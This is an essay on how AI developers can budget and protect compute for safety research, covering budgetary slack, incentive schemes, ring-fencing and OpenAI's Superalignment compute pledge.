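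Leadership's own interests are the hardest part to fit into the theory. The models generally treat the superior's gain as the company's and focus on how to stop the subordinate from reducing it. *Who's the boss?* (2018) reviews the different ways researchers have characterised the superior. That choice matters here because leaders of an AI company profit from faster capability research, while much of the danger falls on people outside the company. A top-down budget that looks efficient for the company could still provide too little safety.

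Letting a team help set its own budget usually raises the worry that it will ask for too much. That worry should count for less at an AI developer than at an ordinary company. If leadership tends to allocate too little to safety, a request that is somewhat too high may bring the total closer to the right amount. But relying on the two errors to cancel out would be unwise. A more dependable check is for someone who gains nothing from how the chips are divided, such as an independent director, to see both the company's compute figures and the team's proposal before leadership decides on the total.

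### Leadership sets the total, teams choose the projects

The obvious compromise is for leadership to set the total budget for safety research and let the safety teams decide how to use it. Leadership still decides how to divide resources between safety, customers and capability research, and the people who understand the safety experiments choose which ones to run. Teams also have less reason to pad their estimates, because overstating what one project needs leaves less for their others.

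The most relevant evidence is *How Top-Down and Bottom-Up Budgeting affect Budget Slack and Performance* (Kramer and Hartmann, 2014), a survey of managers in 127 German firms. It distinguished between who issued the budget guidelines and who wrote the first proposal. Guidelines from the top were associated with a more businesslike relationship, in which managers exchange defined work for defined rewards, and that relationship was associated with less budget padding. First proposals from below were associated with a relationship based more on trust and mutual obligation, which was associated with better performance. A company could therefore get some of both benefits by having leadership issue the guidelines and the teams write the first draft. But this is one survey in one country, and companies with trusting relationships may simply be more willing to let managers write proposals.

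An experiment by Arnold and Gillenkirch compared two ways of dividing budget decisions between headquarters and a manager. In one, headquarters announced a budget, the manager reported a project's cost, and headquarters decided whether to go ahead. In the other, headquarters gave the manager the budget and the authority to decide. The effect of delegating the decision depended on whether headquarters could commit to the budget. A safety team that expects to lose half its budget in June will plan differently from one that expects to keep it. *Strategic Resource Allocation*, which models the same choice, adds that the penalty for failure and the difficulty of the project also matter.

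Under the compromise, leadership may set the size of the safety budget without knowing what the teams need. Suppose the developer with 1,000 units of compute, which now uses 30 for safety research, decides on 50 for next year because that is 5% of the total. The team has three projects in mind, which it ranks in this order of importance: a deception test on the company's largest model (35 units), an interpretability project (20) and a set of studies on small models (10). None of them would work with less compute.

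| Envelope | What the team runs | Unused | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Interpretability, small models | 0 | Deception test |
| 45 | Deception test, small models | 0 | Interpretability |
| 50 | Deception test, small models | 5 | Interpretability |
| 55 | Deception test, interpretability | 0 | Small models |
| 65 | All three | 0 | Nothing |

The team can do no more with 50 units than with 45, but with 55 it could have replaced the small-model studies with the interpretability project. Leadership would have no reason to suspect this, because it never asked what the team would do with a different amount. The team might even spend the 5 spare units on something of little value and report that it had used its whole budget.

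Leadership can avoid much of this by asking the safety team for a table like this one before setting the total budget. The team lists what it would run and what it would leave out at several budget sizes. Leadership then chooses the total and explains why. After that, the team can change its projects without permission as long as it stays within the total. The team could still overstate its needs by listing 35 units for the deception test, but leadership would have a specific claim to check.

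The envelope should also leave out costs that leadership controls. If leadership adds a model release in the middle of the year, and its safety tests take 15 units, an envelope of 50 has only 35 left for research, which is enough only for the deception test. Leadership would have cut the research budget without deciding to. It is better to charge those tests to the release, so that the people planning the launch see its full cost.

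Testing time needs a similar arrangement, because the people who gain most from an early launch usually set its date. The testers can propose how many days they need and list what they would do in that time. If leadership wants to release the model in ten days instead of twenty, it has to say which tests to drop.

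## Getting honest requests when teams know more than leadership

A safety team may request 35 units of compute for a deception test while expecting to need only 25, and leadership sees only the request. The extra 10 units are budgetary slack, the amount a team requests beyond what it expects to need.

Teams often pad their requests to protect themselves against cuts. Suppose leadership cuts every request by 20% because it assumes that everyone pads. A team that needs 40 units gets only 32 if it asks honestly, so it has to ask for 50. If leadership notices the padding and starts cutting by 30%, the team has to ask for 57. Both sides usually have some idea that this is happening. In a survey Onsi published in 1973, 80% of middle managers said they bargained for slack, and top managers said they knew roughly how much of it their budgets contained.

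A safety team may also ask for too little. Suppose an experiment needs 60 units of compute and the team values the result at 100 points. A smaller version needs 20 units and is worth 30 points. The team can submit only one request, and thinks the large one has a 20% chance of approval and the small one a 90% chance. The small request is worth 27 points on average and the large one 20, so the team asks for 20 units. Leadership approves, and may conclude that safety research doesn't need much compute. Past refusals, like those OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received, make teams more likely to ask for too little.

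Honest mistakes make both problems harder to spot. If safety teams are as optimistic as the weapons developers Marshall and Meckling studied, a team might expect to need 40 units, pad its request to 50 and end up needing 80. In a survey of Fortune 500 companies, 80% of respondents thought the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. Of those, 37% thought the exaggeration was intentional and 36% blamed inexperience.

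### What raises and lowers slack

Accounting researchers have studied slack heavily, mostly through experiments. Studies published in leading accounting and business ethics journals by early 2018 suggest that several factors affect it.

| Influence | Effect on slack |
|---|---|
| The team knows more than leadership | Raises it, by an amount that depends on participation and information systems, among other things |
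| The team helps to set the budget | Raises it in some studies, lowers it in others |
| Pay rewards accurate forecasts instead of low targets | Lowers it |
| People care about fairness or their reputation | Lowers it |
| People have ethical concerns | No clear effect |
| Social norms discourage padding | Lowers it, depending on what peers do |

A developer can address the first of these by recording how much past experiments used. If the last three deception tests took 20–25 units each, a request for 35 needs an explanation. In an experiment with students, Abdel-Rahim and Stevens (2018) found that a more precise information system made budget reports more honest, although the effect was weaker when the system was less accurate. Records help less with new kinds of experiments.

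### Why leadership may have to accept some padding

Antle and Eppen (1985), in *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting*, show that when managers know more than headquarters, the best available policy typically leads to slack in some cases and rationing in others. They define slack as resources beyond the minimum that a task requires. Rationing occurs when headquarters withholds resources that would have earned more than they cost.

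The safety project in the previous section, which is worth 100 units of compute to leadership, shows why. The project is equally likely to need 20, 40, 60 or 80 units, and only the team knows which. Suppose leadership sets a ceiling, and the team asks for the full ceiling whenever it can do the project for that amount.

| Ceiling | Average loss from slack | Average loss from refused projects | Leadership's average gain |
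|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| 40 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| 60 | 15 | 5 | 30 |
| 80 | 30 | 0 | 20 |

With a ceiling of 60, leadership refuses a project that needs 80 units of compute and is worth 100. To approve it, leadership would have to raise the ceiling to 80, and the team would then ask for 80 even when the project needed only 20. Under the 60-unit ceiling, a project has to be worth at least 1.67 times the compute it receives, although any project worth more than its compute would be a gain. In Antle and Eppen's best policy, headquarters also requires projects to return more than its cost of capital.

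The best ceiling depends on what the project is worth. If this one were worth more than 140 units instead of 100, leadership would do best with a ceiling of 80, because it would lose more by refusing the project than by funding the padding. A test that could stop a dangerous release is probably worth many times the compute it uses. Leadership should fund such tests generously, accept some waste, and keep strict ceilings for projects whose value is closer to the compute they need. It also has to count a project's value to people outside the company, or it will set the ceilings too low.

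A ceiling works only if leadership keeps to it, because a team that expects leadership to give way will ask for 80 every time. Refusing good projects also isn't always the best policy. In *Project Evaluation and Control in Decentralized Firms*, Paik and Sen (1995) modeled results as depending on the manager's effort as well as on capital, and found that rationing need not be the only rational outcome.

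### How honest people are without being paid for it

The manager in Antle and Eppen's model takes every unit available, but most people don't. Douthit and Stevens report that participants in experiments published by Evans, Hannan and colleagues in 2001 showed a concern for honesty in their budget proposals, which could make budgeting more efficient for the firm. The result may also reflect a desire to be fair, because a participant who pads less leaves more money for the other side.

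Lying is easier to isolate in simpler experiments, in which people report a private result and receive more money for reporting a higher one. Across more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes 500-fold or repeating the decision up to 50 times made little difference. If a safety team took only a quarter of the slack available under the 80-unit ceiling in the example above, leadership would gain 42.5 units on average, compared with at most 30 with a team that takes all the slack it can.

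A safety team will probably pad its requests more than that. In laboratory experiments, managers reported less honestly when other people shared the benefit. They also misreported more when they got no direct benefit from the slack, apparently because that made misreporting easier to justify. The head of a safety team who adds 10 units to a request earns nothing from it, helps eight colleagues and may believe that the work protects the public, so they would probably feel less guilty than a student who pockets a few extra dollars.

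Asking for a factual statement of costs may help, since Douthit and Stevens found that it reduced padding in most of their conditions. But superiors were also more likely to reject a budget that contained a factual claim about cost than one of the same size without such a claim, even though rejecting it cost them money. They seem to have been punishing suspected lies. A safety team that has seen leadership do this may cut its next request to an amount nobody will question.

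### Paying teams to forecast accurately

A company can pay people more when their forecasts are accurate, instead of relying on their honesty. Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988), in *Participative budgeting*, tested this by having participants act as subordinates who helped set their own budgets and then did a production task. Some worked under a pay scheme designed to encourage truthfulness, and others under one that rewarded a low target. In half the conditions, the subordinates knew more than their superior about how much they could produce.

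Slack was significantly lower under the truth-inducing pay scheme when subordinates knew more than their superior, but it did not differ significantly between the schemes when the superior knew as much as they did. The effect of the pay scheme on performance also depended on whether subordinates knew more. So paying for accuracy seems to help where leadership lacks information, at least for simple tasks with measurable output.

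The Soviet Union tried such a scheme on a much larger scale from 1971. Factory managers had learned to understate what they could produce, because a low target was easier to beat. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analysed the reform, which let each enterprise choose its own target after planners proposed one. A higher target brought a larger planned bonus. The enterprise then earned a little extra for each unit above its target and lost more than that for each unit below it.

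Suppose a scheme gives a team 2 points for each unit it forecasts, adds 1 for each unit it produces above the forecast and subtracts 3 for each unit it falls short. A team that knows it will produce 100 units scores highest by forecasting 100.

| Forecast | Pay for the forecast | Adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | +20 | 180 |
| 90 | 180 | +10 | 190 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 110 | 220 | −30 | 190 |
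| 120 | 240 | −60 | 180 |

Raising a team's forecast by one unit earns it 2 points. If output turns out higher than the forecast, the team gives up the 1 point that unit would have earned as surplus, for a net gain of 1. If output falls short, the team loses 3 points, for a net loss of 1. A team that is unsure of its output should therefore raise its forecast until output is equally likely to land above or below it, which is the median of what the team expects.

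Weitzman's general rule lets leadership choose how cautious the forecasts should be. If a is the pay for each unit above the forecast, b the pay for each forecast unit and c the deduction for each missing unit, with 0 < a < b < c, then the best forecast is the one for which

probability of meeting the forecast = (c − b) ÷ (c − a)

With values of 1, 2 and 3, the team gives a forecast that it expects to meet half the time. If the deduction rises from 3 to 5, the team gives a lower forecast that it expects to meet three times out of four. That would suit a developer that is about to promise a launch date and would lose more from a late test than it would gain from an early one. People who dislike risk will forecast even more cautiously.

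The scheme doesn't fully remove the ratchet effect, in which a good result raises the next target. Weitzman also noted signs that some enterprises struggled to understand the scheme and that planners were unsure how strictly to apply it when something unforeseen happened. He called it a clever innovation but wanted to see how it worked in practice before making a final judgement.

Weitzman also suggests using the scheme to get honest cost estimates from contractors. For compute, a developer could charge a team 2 points for each unit it forecasts, refund 1 for each unit it doesn't use and charge 3 for each unit it uses beyond the forecast. A team that needs 100 units would spend 200 points with an accurate forecast and 220 with one that was 20 units too high or too low.

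This works less well when the amount of compute a project might need varies widely. Suppose a test for hidden goals is equally likely to take 60 or 180 units. The team's expected charge is 300 points for any forecast from 60 to 180, so it has no reason to prefer one forecast in that range, and leadership learns very little from the number it picks. Leadership would learn more by asking for both possible amounts and their probabilities. The team can also reduce its charge by running a smaller or less careful experiment, which saves compute but defeats the purpose of the budget.

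### Why the scheme breaks for safety research

Weitzman's analysis assumes fixed inputs and a fixed mix of products. A factory that makes one kind of bolt nearly meets these assumptions, but a safety team chooses what to work on.

Suppose a developer pays its safety team based on how many flaws the team forecasts and then finds in a model. In a year, the team could find 100 minor flaws, or it could find 20 and also develop a dependable test for deception. Forecasting and finding 100 flaws earns 200 points, while doing the same for 20 earns 40, so the team would lose 160 points by developing the test. A bigger penalty for inaccurate forecasts would not help, because the team's forecast would be honest and accurate either way.

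Leadership could add points for the test, but it would have to decide in advance what counts as dependable and how many flaws the test is worth. If anyone knew that, the research would be much easier to budget for. Flaw counts also depend on more than the team's work. A safer model has fewer flaws to find, and an AI agent can turn one flaw into thirty reports that differ only in wording.

Paying for accurate forecasts is more practical for routine work, such as estimating how many days a standard set of tests will take. But leadership can usually estimate that from past releases, and Chow and colleagues found no significant benefit when the superior already had the information. For research, a developer can still record forecasts and discuss the errors with the team, as long as it doesn't tie anyone's bonus to forecast accuracy.

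### Paying teams for each other's results

Leadership can also make each team care about what the others could do with the same compute. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, worked out pay rules that lead the managers of separate units to share accurate information and act as a team. In the version companies could use for budgeting, each unit's pay depends on its own actual result plus the results the other units forecast for the compute they receive.

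Suppose two safety teams want the same block of chips, and leadership gives it to the team that forecasts the more valuable result. Team A expects to produce something worth 30 points and team B something worth 40. If both tell the truth, B gets the chips and A is credited with B's forecast of 40 points. If A claims 50 instead, A gets the chips and B produces nothing without them, so A is credited only with the 30 points it produces, 10 fewer than if it had told the truth.

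The weakness is that B can raise A's pay without lowering its own. If B forecasts 60 instead of 40, B still gets the chips and still earns 40 from its own result, but A now receives 60. A can do the same for B next time. Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes (2006), in *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting*, found this sort of cooperation in an experiment where participants could send each other anonymous messages. Under the Groves mechanism, the participants colluded steadily and pay costs rose. Under ordinary profit sharing, which theory ranks lower, the messages helped them coordinate and made resource allocation more efficient, and headquarters did better than under the Groves mechanism.

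Safety teams at one company know each other and can talk informally, so they would find it easier to collude than anonymous participants did. Profit sharing has a different drawback, because it would reward them for a quick launch. To get the benefit of coordination, a developer could instead let its safety teams discuss their proposals openly and divide a common pool, without tying anyone's pay to the result.

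### Competition for scarce compute

Leadership may hope that competition for resources can replace a pay scheme as a way to keep requests honest. An experiment by Fisher, Maines and colleagues (2002), in *Using budgets for performance evaluation*, seems to support this. When the budgets people proposed were used both to evaluate their performance and to allocate scarce resources, slack disappeared, and effort and performance rose.

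But slack in that experiment meant setting oneself too low a target. People who promised little presumably risked getting few resources, which gave them a reason to promise more. A safety team asking for compute can promise more than it delivers, because it may be years before anyone can tell whether its research was any good. Ozbas (2003) models companies in which specialist managers compete for funds by exaggerating what their projects will earn, even though being found out could hurt their careers. The problem gets worse as the company becomes more integrated. The remedies Ozbas considers include rigid budgets and job rotation.

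How much people exaggerate also depends on how many projects the company can fund. In *Capital rationing, competition, and misrepresentation in budget forecasts* (Brüggen and Luft, 2011), one participant allocated capital among three others, who each proposed one project. There was enough capital for one, two or all three projects, and misrepresentation was highest when there was enough for two.

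Brüggen and Luft's results fit the explanation that people dislike misrepresenting their projects and do it when it is likely enough to pay. A lie will probably earn nothing when there is money for only one project, and it is unnecessary when there is money for all three. The results don't fit another possibility they had considered, that people exaggerate most when competition is fiercest, because they need to or because it seems more acceptable.

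The safety team in the previous section had projects needing 35, 20 and 10 units. If a different researcher leads each project, a budget of 55 puts them in much the same position as Brüggen and Luft's middle group, because it covers any two of the projects but not all three. Another 10 units would fund all three and remove the reason to exaggerate. Fiercer competition might also produce more honest requests, but the company would lose good projects, and some researchers would stop asking.

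When compute is scarce, teams have a reason to collect better evidence, such as by running a small pilot before asking for a large experiment. That helps leadership choose, although it may still have two good projects and compute for only one. Capability teams will often find such evidence easier to produce, since a pilot that improves a benchmark score needs no further explanation. So it's fairer to have safety teams compete with each other for a safety budget than with capability teams for the whole company's compute.

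### Slack worth keeping

A team with no spare compute can't try an idea that comes up after the budget closes. Cyert and March made a general version of this argument in 1963, as described in *Capital Budgeting, the Hold-up Problem, and Information System Design* (Arya, Fellingham and colleagues, 2000). Slack, or spare resources, allows experiments that a tight budget would never have approved. The usual example is the accidental discovery behind Post-it Notes at 3M. Cyert and March also recognised that organisations short of money innovate because they have to, but thought this tended to produce short-term fixes.

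One successful product is weak evidence that slack helps, since people rarely report slack that led nowhere. Arya and colleagues give a more precise reason to leave some slack in a budget. In their model, a manager must work to find a good project before headquarters decides how much to fund it. If headquarters can work out the project's exact cost and take back every saving, the manager gains nothing from the search and puts less effort into it. Headquarters may therefore do better with a less detailed or later report on costs.

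For example, a safety researcher might spend six weeks redesigning an experiment so that it needs 35 units instead of 60. If leadership immediately moves the 25 saved units to another team, the researcher has less reason to do this again. If the researcher can keep 10 of them for an experiment they choose, both sides gain. Arya and colleagues stress that the chance to gain more slack by searching harder motivates the manager. Giving every team an extra 10 units regardless of what it does would not have that effect.

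Spare resources may also make a budget seem fairer. *Influence of budgetary slack and elements of the budgetary process*, a survey of 114 managers, found that slack was closely linked to how fair managers thought both the budget process and its results were. The proposed explanation is that slack protects managers from events they can't control and reduces fights over resources. But a survey can't show which came first, and managers who get more than they need have an obvious reason to call the process fair.

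Companies can budget for slack openly instead of leaving teams to hide it in their estimates. Davila and Wouters (2005), who studied four organisations, describe slack that a company deliberately builds into the budget and ties to stated conditions. A developer could give each safety team the compute in its best estimate plus, say, 10% for unplanned experiments, on condition that the team records what it tried. Leadership would then know how much slack there was, and teams would have less need to disguise it. Too much spare compute would let weak projects continue for too long, so a developer would have to work out the right amount from its own records.

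### Checks a developer can run

The simplest check is to compare the compute a team requested with what it used. A team that asks for 50 units and uses 30 either padded its request or changed its plans. But a team that knows about the check can use up the rest on experiments it doesn't need. If it uses 3 units a month for ten months and 9 in each of the last two, its total of 48 is close to its request, but the jump at the end needs an explanation. There may be a good one, such as a large experiment that took ten months to prepare.

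Leadership can learn more from patterns like these than from totals. *Screening budgets* (Wagner, Miller and Zeckhauser, 2005) argues that budget authorities can infer how productive a unit is from how it spends across categories and over time, and can give larger budgets to the more productive units. A team could defeat a simple version of this screening by spreading its unnecessary runs evenly over the year. It would have less reason to do so if it could carry half of its unused compute into the next year and leadership didn't cut the next budget by the same amount.

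None of this detects a team that asks for too little. If a team requests 20 units for a cut-down experiment and uses all 20, its record looks perfect. When leadership asks teams what they would run at several budget sizes, it can include a budget twice as large as they expect to get. It can also keep a list of projects that researchers considered but did not propose. Some teams will fill this list with weak ideas to make the shortage look worse, so leadership can ask for a ranking and examine only the top few.

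Leadership can catch padding by getting a second opinion before approving the budget. They could show an experiment's design to a researcher from another team, without the requested amount, and ask what it should cost. If the team says 35 and the reviewer says 22, they can go through the difference together. Reviewers may be generous if they expect the same colleagues to review them next month, much as participants in the Groves experiment did each other favours. Choosing reviewers at random, and sometimes from outside the company, makes it harder to exchange favours, although an outsider may not know what the company's largest model costs to run.

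Audits after the work is done are more reliable because the actual costs are known. Brüggen and Luft expect them to be most valuable when there is money for some projects but not all, which probably describes most safety budgets. A developer could audit a random fifth of its projects each year. Teams can protect themselves by writing vague requests that fit any outcome, so each request should state its assumptions, for example 70 runs on the largest model at half a unit each. If the company then releases a model that costs twice as much to run, the auditor can see why the 70 runs took 70 units instead of 35. If the team did only 40 runs, the auditor can ask why it didn't do the other 30.

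Safety teams can also check each other's requests. Fisher and colleagues found that showing people their co-workers' budgets and performance reduced padding when the company didn't use the budgets to allocate resources. Sharing requests takes little effort, but if everyone pads by a fifth, newcomers will soon learn to do the same.

Safety teams should also be able to check leadership's claims. When leadership says there are no chips to spare, someone on the safety team should be able to see a log of which chips are idle and what the rest are doing. Leadership could get around this by filling spare chips with unimportant capability jobs, so the log should show each job's priority as well as its size.

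## Keeping the allocation from being taken back

A developer can promise its safety teams 50 units of compute in January and take back 20 by June because a launch is late or a competitor has released a better model. The best-documented example is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company announced with a large pledge of compute and disbanded ten months later.

### The Superalignment pledge

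OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) described a new team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company wanted to solve the core technical problems in four years, and promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work over that period.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, in practice, the team got its compute from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which leadership reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that leadership routinely turned down its flex requests, even though its total never came close to 20%. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control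 a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. Several thought that without Sutskever, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its compute. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other work. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

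Two years later, a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, gave a more specific figure. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its actual resources at 1–2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly replied that the commitment had never been realistic.

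In July 2024, U.S. senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research. OpenAI replied that it was still upholding its commitment, which it described as at least 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, to be used over several years. It said the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. NDTV (2024) described the commitment as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. Like the senators, it left out the words "secured to date", which substantially change the amount.

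It seems well established that the team was short of compute, since Leike said so under his own name. The 1–2% figure is less certain because it comes from people's memories of the allocation, and OpenAI has published no records that would confirm or refute it.

### What 20% could mean

One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the year it makes such a pledge, and its compute quadruples every year. The table shows three ways to read the pledge, with safety compute as a share of the company's compute for each year.

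| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units spread evenly over four years | 5% | 1.25% | 0.31% | 0.08% | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 5% | 1.25% | 0.31% | 80 |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1,700 |

The most generous reading gives the safety teams 85 times as much compute as the least generous. OpenAI's wording rules out the reading in the third row, although many people understood the promise that way. Under the reading in the first row, the company would keep its promise by using less than 0.25% of its four-year compute total.

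The company could also leave most of the 20 units until the end. If it provided 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth, those 17 units would take only 0.27% of that year's compute. Delay lets the company meet its pledge with a much smaller share of its compute, but it also makes the compute less useful to the safety team, because each experiment on a larger model needs more of it.

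So the reports don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's statement. If the team got 1–2% of the company's compute in the first year, that was well below the 5% it would have received under an even schedule. But OpenAI never published a schedule, and the four years don't end until July 2027.

The purpose of the compute also became broader. In 2023, OpenAI pledged it to aligning superintelligent AI. The company expected many teams to contribute, but said this effort was in addition to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. Its reply to the senators was about AI safety in general. If ordinary safety work on current products counts, the company could reach 20 units without giving any more chips to the researchers it hired for the original problem.

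A pledge would leave less room for argument if it stated the amount for each quarter, the type of chip, the work that counts and who can change the pledge. For example, the developer with 1,000 units a year could promise 12 units a quarter for research on methods that do not exist yet, using the same generation of chips as its capability researchers. The safety team would then know by the end of March whether the company had kept its promise for the first quarter.

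### Why shared pools lose safety compute

Gan notes that Anthropic also runs its compute as a shared pool, divided among research, model development, customers and internal use. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent years building software that assigns work to different kinds of chips at several cloud providers. This keeps costs down. Software like this also makes it easier to move compute between teams, since nobody has to touch the hardware.

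Some needs are much easier to see than others. Suppose a developer allocates its safety teams 4 units a month. In March, a product launch needs one more unit, and a delay would reduce sales. Postponing a safety experiment by a month does no harm that anyone can measure, so leadership moves the unit. It makes the same choice for the same reason every month after that. By December, the safety teams have lost 10 of their 48 units, although nobody ever decided to cut their budget by about a fifth.

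A ring-fenced budget makes the safety allocation harder to take back. Leadership can still move the compute to another use, but only through a recorded decision that names the person responsible. A director can then total the transfers, even if each one was small. This prevents small transfers from adding up to a large cut that nobody chose, though it doesn't guarantee that leadership will make better decisions.

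A developer can reserve particular chips for the safety team or guarantee it a number of chip-hours in the shared pool. Reserved chips are easier to check, since someone can see whether the safety team is using them, but they become outdated. A team could keep every chip it was promised and still end up on the oldest cluster, as Superalignment did. Guaranteed hours avoid this if the agreement specifies which chips they apply to and how long a job may wait in the queue.

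### Protecting long projects

Companies that develop ordinary products also find that urgent work takes resources from long projects. Many divide their development budget into "strategic buckets", each reserved for one type of work. One bucket might pay for small improvements and another for radical innovation, so that a rush of small improvements can't use up the money for innovation.

Chao and Kavadias (2008), in *A Theoretical Framework for Managing the New Product Development Portfolio*, model the choice between the two types. A project has the same chance of success, p, in each period. It costs c per period and pays V when it succeeds, and then it stops. If the company commits to it for m periods, and a later payoff is worth as much as an early one, the expected return is

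(p × V − c) × (1 − (1 − p)^m) ÷ p

The first bracket is the expected gain from each period the project is still running. The rest is the expected number of periods it will run.

Suppose a small safety project is worth 20 points, costs 2 points a quarter and has a 50% chance of success each quarter. A radical project, such as a new way to detect deception, is worth 150 points, costs 3 points a quarter and has a 5% chance of success each quarter.

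| Quarters committed | Small project | Radical project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 14.0 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 15.0 | 16.7 |
| 8 | 15.9 | 30.3 |
| 16 | 16.0 | 50.4 |

If leadership reassesses the budget every quarter and considers only the next quarter's likely results, it will choose the small project every time. The radical project becomes the better choice once the company commits to it for a year, and after two years its expected return is almost twice as high.

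This result depends on small projects running out. If the team could always start another one worth 20 points, it would gain 8 points every quarter and the radical project would never catch up. In safety research, small projects plausibly do run out. The tenth fix for a familiar kind of misuse is probably worth less than the first, and no number of such fixes adds up to a dependable test for deception.

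A commitment also has to be believable. Chao and Kavadias consider the possibility that a change in technology or the market cuts the work short, and losing the budget would affect this calculation in the same way. If the company might cancel after one quarter, a one-year radical project is the better choice only if the chance of cancellation is below 33%. For a two-year project, the limit is 80%. A team that has lost its compute before may therefore be right to choose small projects, even if leadership says it wants ambitious ones.

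The end date of a commitment also affects which projects are worth doing. In a version of the model where the company chooses again each period, it is best to do the radical work first and switch once to small projects as the end approaches. With the figures above, the switch comes in the last quarter. A ring-fence that expires every December would push teams towards quick results each autumn. The company could avoid this by renewing the ring-fence every six months, so that the team always has at least 18 months guaranteed.

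The model doesn't determine how large each bucket should be. Radical work has an advantage when many unknown connections affect a product's performance, while small steps do better when what works changes often. Both conditions are common in safety research, because nobody understands most of what happens inside a large AI model, and a new one may replace it within months.

*Strategic Resource Allocation* (Hutchison-Krupat and Kavadias, 2015), the model of top-down and bottom-up decisions, adds that buckets work because project managers face a penalty for failure. With the right penalties, buckets could achieve the best possible allocation. But larger penalties may lead the company to choose a narrower scope and turn down projects that would have paid off. Penalising safety researchers for negative results would be a bad way to make buckets work, since most radical projects fail. A developer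 could instead hold the head of a bucket responsible for spending it on the agreed type of work.

Buckets are useful within the safety budget too, because testing the next model is always more urgent than research on later ones. Kahn reported that after the Superalignment team broke up, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work for future ones. A company could make that change without reducing its safety share, but separate budgets for testing and long-term research would at least make the change visible.

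### What cuts do in the middle of a year

Some reallocations correct mistakes. Grabner and Moers (2021), in *Determinants and Consequences of Budget Reallocations*, studied a large consumer goods manufacturer that divided its marketing budget among product lines and then changed the shares during the year. They compared the share each line received with the best initial share, which they calculated from factors including the line's growth potential and how strongly marketing affected its sales.

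Product lines that were given too much at first were more likely to have money taken away later, but those given too little were no more likely to get extra. Grabner and Moers think the company was partly correcting for lobbying by managers of weaker product lines, who had asked for more than they deserved. Grabner and Moers couldn't observe the lobbying directly, and they acknowledge that other causes might explain some of the pattern.

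Even so, the changes did not have the effect the company wanted. Product lines whose budgets were cut tended to do worse in market share. Extra money helped product lines reach their sales targets in the last quarter but didn't increase their market share. The proposed explanation is that managers plan around their initial budget, so they can't carry out the plan after a cut and don't use unexpected extra money efficiently.

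This evidence comes from one company's marketing, and some of the product lines that lost money may have been in decline anyway. But the explanation fits research at least as well. If leadership takes back the remaining 15 units of a 35-unit deception test, the 20 units already used may produce nothing. Giving the team 15 units in December may not fix this, because the engineer who prepared the test may have moved to another project. So a developer that has to cut its safety budget should try to do so before experiments start, and let those already running finish.

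An AI developer would also find it hard to copy the first half of the exercise. The manufacturer could use sales figures to estimate which product lines had too much money. A developer has no such figures for safety research, so it could easily mistake a project with slow results for one that never deserved its budget.

### Reserving compute that nobody can store

A developer may also want a reserve of compute that it leaves unassigned until a stated event occurs. For example, it might release the reserve if a new model turns out to be unusually good at hacking and needs extra tests. However, the developer can't save chip-hours the way it can save money. If 100 chips stand idle throughout January, it can't use those hours in February.

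A compute reserve therefore has to be a right to use chips later, which other teams can borrow in the meantime. Suppose the safety teams lend 1% of the company's chips to capability research for a month in January, and the company's total compute doubles by July. Repaying the same number of chip-hours in July would take only 0.5% of that month's total. If the newest model needs twice as much compute to run, that repayment would cover only half as many experiments as the safety teams gave up. Repaying 1% of the July total would cover the full number.

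The right is also of little use if everyone else needs the chips at the same time. This is likely, because safety teams tend to need extra compute just before a launch. The company should lend the reserve only for work it can interrupt, such as experiments that regularly save their progress. Taking chips back from paying customers at a few hours' notice would be much harder.

OpenAI's flex compute served some of the same purposes as a reserve, but the Superalignment team had no right to it, and leadership could refuse each request. Under a stronger rule, testers would get 15 units within two days if a model passed an agreed threshold on hacking tests, unless the chief executive refused in writing. Grabner and Moers' findings suggest that the team should also plan how to use those units in advance, so that it knows what to run when they arrive.

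### Who controls the money

Protection for a safety budget is weak if the person who can remove it is also responsible for launching the model. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a similar problem at NASA in its 2003 report on the loss of the space shuttle and its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request.

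The board found that NASA's safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its resources, so pressure over costs and deadlines could influence safety decisions without anyone intending it. The board recommended an independent technical authority to decide on exceptions to technical requirements. NASA headquarters would fund this authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff.

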